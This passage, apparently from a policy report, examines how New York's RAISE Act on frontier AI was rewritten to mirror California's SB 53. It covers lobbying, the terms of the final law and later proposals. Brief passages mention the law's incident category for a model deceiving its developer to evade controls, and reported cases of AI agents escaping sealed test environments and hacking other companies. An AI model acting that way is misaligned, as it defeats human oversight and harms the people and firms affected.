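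The group could also have stayed below the registration threshold. Under the law as given in Justia's *Statement of Registration* (2022), a lobbyist did not have to register if its pay and expenses for lobbying came to $5,000 a year or less. A few letters might cost no more than that in staff time, but regular meetings in Albany would probably cost more. Chamber of Progress's director of state and local government relations for the Northeast could have held such meetings. The Virginia Public Access Project lists the director, who registered as a lobbyist in Virginia in October 2024.

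Alphabet was lobbying in Albany itself, so its subsidiary Google, one of Chamber of Progress's funders, did not depend on the group to reach officials there. Chamber of Progress could add a coalition and its standing with Democrats.

The bill's sponsors complained mostly about pressure from investors. Bores told Transformer that he had sent the leading AI companies a draft about a year before and another in December 2024, and that some had responded in detail. By contrast, he said, "venture capital groups in California" had declined to propose edits and were now spending money to kill the bill. Gounardes told San Francisco Public Press that during the negotiations over the amendment "we felt a lot of pressure from the VC community", and named Andreessen Horowitz.

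## What did the chapter amendment change, and how close was it to what the group wanted?

Hochul responded to the competing appeals on December 9, 2025, the day the RAISE Act formally reached her. She sent lawmakers a redline, a marked-up copy of the bill that crossed out the entire text and replaced it with California's SB 53, almost word for word. Governor Gavin Newsom had signed SB 53 on September 29, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025). New York's Legislature had passed the RAISE Act more than three months before that, when there was no California law to follow.

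### The redline and the final deal

News coverage from that week describes the redline, not the final law. The redline removed the ban on releasing dangerous models and a requirement for detailed safety standards, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill*. Lapowsky, in *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*, reported that the redline also capped fines at $1 million and excluded models distilled from larger ones. Its main duties applied only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A source told Lapowsky there was little difference between signing such a bill and vetoing it.

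Lawmakers rejected the redline as written, and for a few days the talks seemed stuck. The sponsors then won back several points, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins*. Companies would have to report a serious incident within 72 hours instead of 15 days, starting when they reasonably believed one had happened. Developers would have to describe "in detail" how they "handle" risks, whereas California asks how they "approach" them. The state would also set up a new office to oversee the law. The fine for repeat violations rose to $3 million.

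Hochul signed the June text on December 19 on those terms. The Assembly version of the amending bill, A9449, appeared on January 6, 2026, and she signed the amendment on March 27. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, a year after California's law, as the law firm Wiley Rein noted in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

### What the final law says

The table compares the RAISE Act as lawmakers passed it with the amended law and California's SB 53. California's terms come from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025), and New York's final terms come from the amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*.

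| | RAISE Act as passed, June 2025 | California's SB 53 | New York's final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Developers that spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models | Any developer of a model trained with over 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million in annual revenue | Same as SB 53 |
| Release ban | Yes, for an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No | No |
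| Harm threshold | 100 or more people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage | More than 50 people, or more than $1 billion, in a single incident | Same as SB 53 |
| Reporting deadline | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
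| Regulator | Attorney general and homeland security division | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services; attorney general sues for fines |

The most significant provision the amendment removed was the release ban. The final law instead requires a large developer to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" explaining how it measures and reduces catastrophic risk. A company that promised in its framework not to release a model above a certain danger level could be fined for breaking that promise, but each company writes its own framework and doesn't have to include such a promise.

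The final law also defines incidents more narrowly. Under the June text, a developer had to report the theft of a model's weights if the theft showed an increased risk of critical harm. The final law requires a report only if the theft results in death or bodily injury. An incident can count without an injury if a model deceives its own developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

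The difference affects whether developers must report the kind of event that worried officials in 2026. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, described several cases of AI agents breaking out of sealed test environments and hacking other companies. The June text covered models that acted on their own in a way that showed an increased risk of critical harm, so a developer might have had to report such a break-in. Under the final law, a developer would probably have to report a break-in that hurt nobody only if the model had deceived the developer or the damage had passed $1 billion.

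The amendment also removed distilled models. Lawmakers had included them to reach companies such as China's DeepSeek, which reportedly trained its models on the output of larger ones. "They just let China off the hook," a source told Lapowsky about the redline, and the final law also omits distilled models. The law would still cover DeepSeek if it trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, but the main duties would apply only if it also had $500 million in revenue.

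Some of the new text is stricter than the June bill. Large developers must send the state, normally every three months, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The June text tied most duties to a model's release, so a company could have used a powerful model internally for months before those duties applied.

New York's law is also stricter than California's in other ways besides its shorter deadline. A large developer must file a disclosure statement to develop, release or operate a frontier model in the state, and must renew it every two years. A privately held company has to name everyone who owns 5 percent or more of it. Large developers also share the cost of running the new office. Failing to file costs $1,000 a day, or $365,000 over a year. That alone would be trivial for a company with $500 million in revenue, but the attorney general can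 also seek the larger fines.

The most important addition may be the office's power to make rules, including new reporting and publication requirements. The law could therefore become stricter without another vote in the Legislature, though the office could not use a reporting rule to bring back the release ban. California gave no agency comparable rulemaking power. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* noted that the Department of Financial Services had been a leading cybersecurity regulator for almost a decade and might seek a similar role in AI.

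Unlike New York's law, California's protects employees who report catastrophic risks and requires large developers to set up an anonymous reporting channel. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) attributed the loss of New York's whistleblower section and annual audits to Hochul's amendment, but lawmakers had cut both before they passed the bill in June.

### How the group's demands fared

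Chamber of Progress wanted Hochul to veto the bill, and she refused. Neither the joint letter nor the published parts of the group's veto letter proposed amendments. Hochul also refused the joint letter's alternative, which was rules aimed at specific misuse. The final law still regulates models before anyone misuses them.

Chamber of Progress also opposed SB 53, the California law that Hochul copied. The California committee's analysis, dated September 11, 2025, lists the group as an opponent, along with the Silicon Valley Leadership Group. Three other business groups, including CCIA, opposed the bill unless lawmakers amended it. By then California's lawmakers had already dropped a plan for independent audits, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. The committee cautioned that some groups might not have had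 time to update their positions after the latest changes. Unless Chamber of Progress changed its mind in the following weeks, Hochul's rewrite was a stricter version of a law the group had opposed.

The amendment partly met Chamber of Progress's demand for no duties before release. It removed the release ban, leaving no provision that lets the state stop a model because it is dangerous. A developer must still publish a report on each new model by the day it comes out, but the report can be a model card, a technical summary that companies often publish anyway. The amendment also dealt with the problem of frequent updates by requiring a new report only when a model is "substantially modified." Large developers explain in their frameworks how they decide when a model has changed that much.

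The amendment did more for startups, largely meeting the group's demand. A young company with no revenue, such as Safe Superintelligence, no longer has to publish a framework, register or pay fees, however much it spends on training. It must still publish basic reports about its models and tell the state about critical incidents, but the clause on fines names only large developers. Startups that build on other companies' models also gained from the removal of the release ban, which had been the most plausible reason for a developer to withhold a model from New York.

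The rewrite removed one protection for small companies. The June text applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models, so cheaper computing alone could not have made a small developer subject to it. The final law counts only computing operations, including those used for fine-tuning, the further training that adapts an existing model. As computing prices fall, more small developers could reach the threshold and take on the basic duties.

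The group got part of what it wanted on misuse by third parties, mostly before Hochul intervened. Developers still have to assess whether a model could help someone build a weapon. But they can be fined for missing documents, false statements, unreported incidents and broken promises, not for an attack someone carries out with their model. The final law keeps the clause from the June version that lets a developer argue that someone else was to blame. It also excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

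DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes a further concession from Hochul's approval memo. If an unrelated company had modified a model, the original developer could describe the limits of its knowledge in its incident report. The reporting section of the amending bill contains no such sentence, but nothing in it would stop a developer from describing those limits.

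The final law also partly met the demand for a narrower geographic reach. It keeps the June text's geographic limit, which still covers almost every widely available model, but makes it easier to comply with both New York's and California's laws. A developer can write one framework for both states, although it needs a faster process for reporting incidents in New York.

Hochul could not grant a federal standard, which Chamber of Progress sought from Congress after the November 2026 elections. She accepted a provision that lets companies report incidents under a federal rule instead, if the new office finds that rule at least as strict. A federal standard might not suit the group any better, since FRONTIER, a bill before Congress in 2026, would apply transparency and reporting duties to any developer above its computing threshold, regardless of revenue, according to *Congress moves at tech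 pace*.

The amendment went against the group on one smaller point. The final law exempts the Empire AI consortium by name, while the joint letter had wrongly said that the original bill already did.

### Why Hochul rewrote the bill

In her approval memo, Hochul wrote that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". That complaint fits the release ban, which rested on the undefined word "unreasonable". It also fits the new list of ten subjects that a framework must cover. But it cannot explain the lower fines or the switch from spending to revenue, because the figures in the June text were already specific. The new text is more specific about what companies must write down than about how safe their models must be.

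The sponsors blamed the industry. Their announcement, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (New York State Senate, 2025), described the signing as a win "despite millions in lobbying by Big Tech firms". Gounardes told City & State that technology and venture capital companies had tried "to literally write their own AI safety laws". One of Lapowsky's sources thought that Leading the Future, the political committee advertising against Bores, had scared the governor. Her office denied that donations affected her decisions.

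There is good evidence that companies asked for something like the redline. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* reported that technology lobbyists had negotiated changes to bring the bill closer to SB 53, arguing that companies needed uniform state rules. Yet Hochul's first offer went further than at least one lobby wanted. During talks with lawmakers, Tech:NYC had preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording to California's, according to Lapowsky's sources, but the redline kept none of it. New York Law Journal (2025) pointed out that the industry also lost on the 15-day deadline.

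California's SB 53 best explains the form of the rewrite, since Hochul copied its text. It also made a veto harder to defend, because she would have been rejecting rules that another large Democratic state had just adopted. When she signed the bill, she said it created "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states". *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2026) suggests that she probably saw the California model as less exposed to an industry backlash. If so, the precedent and industry pressure both favored the rewrite, since companies wanted a lighter bill and a Democratic governor had already signed one in California.

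Some of the industry's gains in New York came from changes to California's SB 53. The California committee said lawmakers had narrowed that bill "to address opposition concerns", and Hochul then adopted the narrower terms. The committee did not say which opponents had obtained which changes, so Chamber of Progress may or may not have contributed to them.

President Trump signed his executive order on December 11, two days after Hochul sent her redline, so it could not have caused the redline. The order directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with his policy. Hochul might have acted in anticipation, since Trump had said that week that an order was coming. But copying SB 53 was an uncertain way to avoid a federal challenge. A leaked draft of the order had named SB 53 as an example of a burdensome law, according to Phillips-Robins and Singer, although the published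 order did not mention it. The order better explains why Hochul signed the bill than why she weakened it, because she could present her signature as a stand against Washington.

### Reactions to the signing

Tech:NYC (2025) thanked Hochul and called alignment with California "a positive step toward reducing patchwork policy". Vanessa Day, director of American Innovators Network, thanked her in *AIN Statement on RAISE Act* for amendments that recognized the needs of small companies, but still worried about a growing patchwork of state rules. Ha (2025) reported in *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety* that OpenAI and Anthropic both expressed support for the law while calling for federal legislation. A search turned up no comment from Chamber of Progress.

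Supporters of regulation saw the law as a first step. Bores said the deal proved that SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety". Travis Hall of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told IAPP for its article *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that the New York and California laws were a starting point.

### The law in late 2026

In early December 2026 the law was weeks from taking effect. In September the new office, DIGIT (Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust), had announced its first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, a former head of compliance at an AI security company. Its registration portal opened on November 10, Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) reported, and large developers had until January 1 to register. Attorney General Letitia James announced an AI enforcement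 unit on November 17, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

The law exempts incident reports from public records requests, as California's does, and the office will publish only anonymous totals, starting in 2028. Companies' frameworks and model reports will be public, with redactions.

By then Illinois had also adopted a law on frontier AI, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), and Hochul was considering stronger measures. In September she said New York could look into an AI "kill switch", a way to shut a system down. A White House official told Spangler that conflicting state laws would undermine American innovation.

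At the end of October, Gounardes and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced a second bill, the RAISE Act 2.0. It would apply to frontier developers that had spent more than $1 billion on development over three years, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). That test would again cover well-funded companies with no products or revenue, though its spending threshold is far higher than the one in the June 2025 text.

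Independent examiners licensed by the state would check the companies' safety practices and risk assessments. The companies would report every quarter on how much of their AI research they had automated. DIGIT could limit the computing power companies used for training and automated research when necessary to reduce catastrophic risks. The attorney general could ask a court to halt dangerous activities, including the release of a model in New York.

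Ben Snyder of Encode told StateScoop that the examiners were among the most important provisions, because regulators and the public still depended largely on what companies chose to disclose. The bill would bring back outside review, which Chamber of Progress opposed in May 2025, and a way to block a release, which Hochul removed that December. A search found no public response to the bill from Chamber of Progress.
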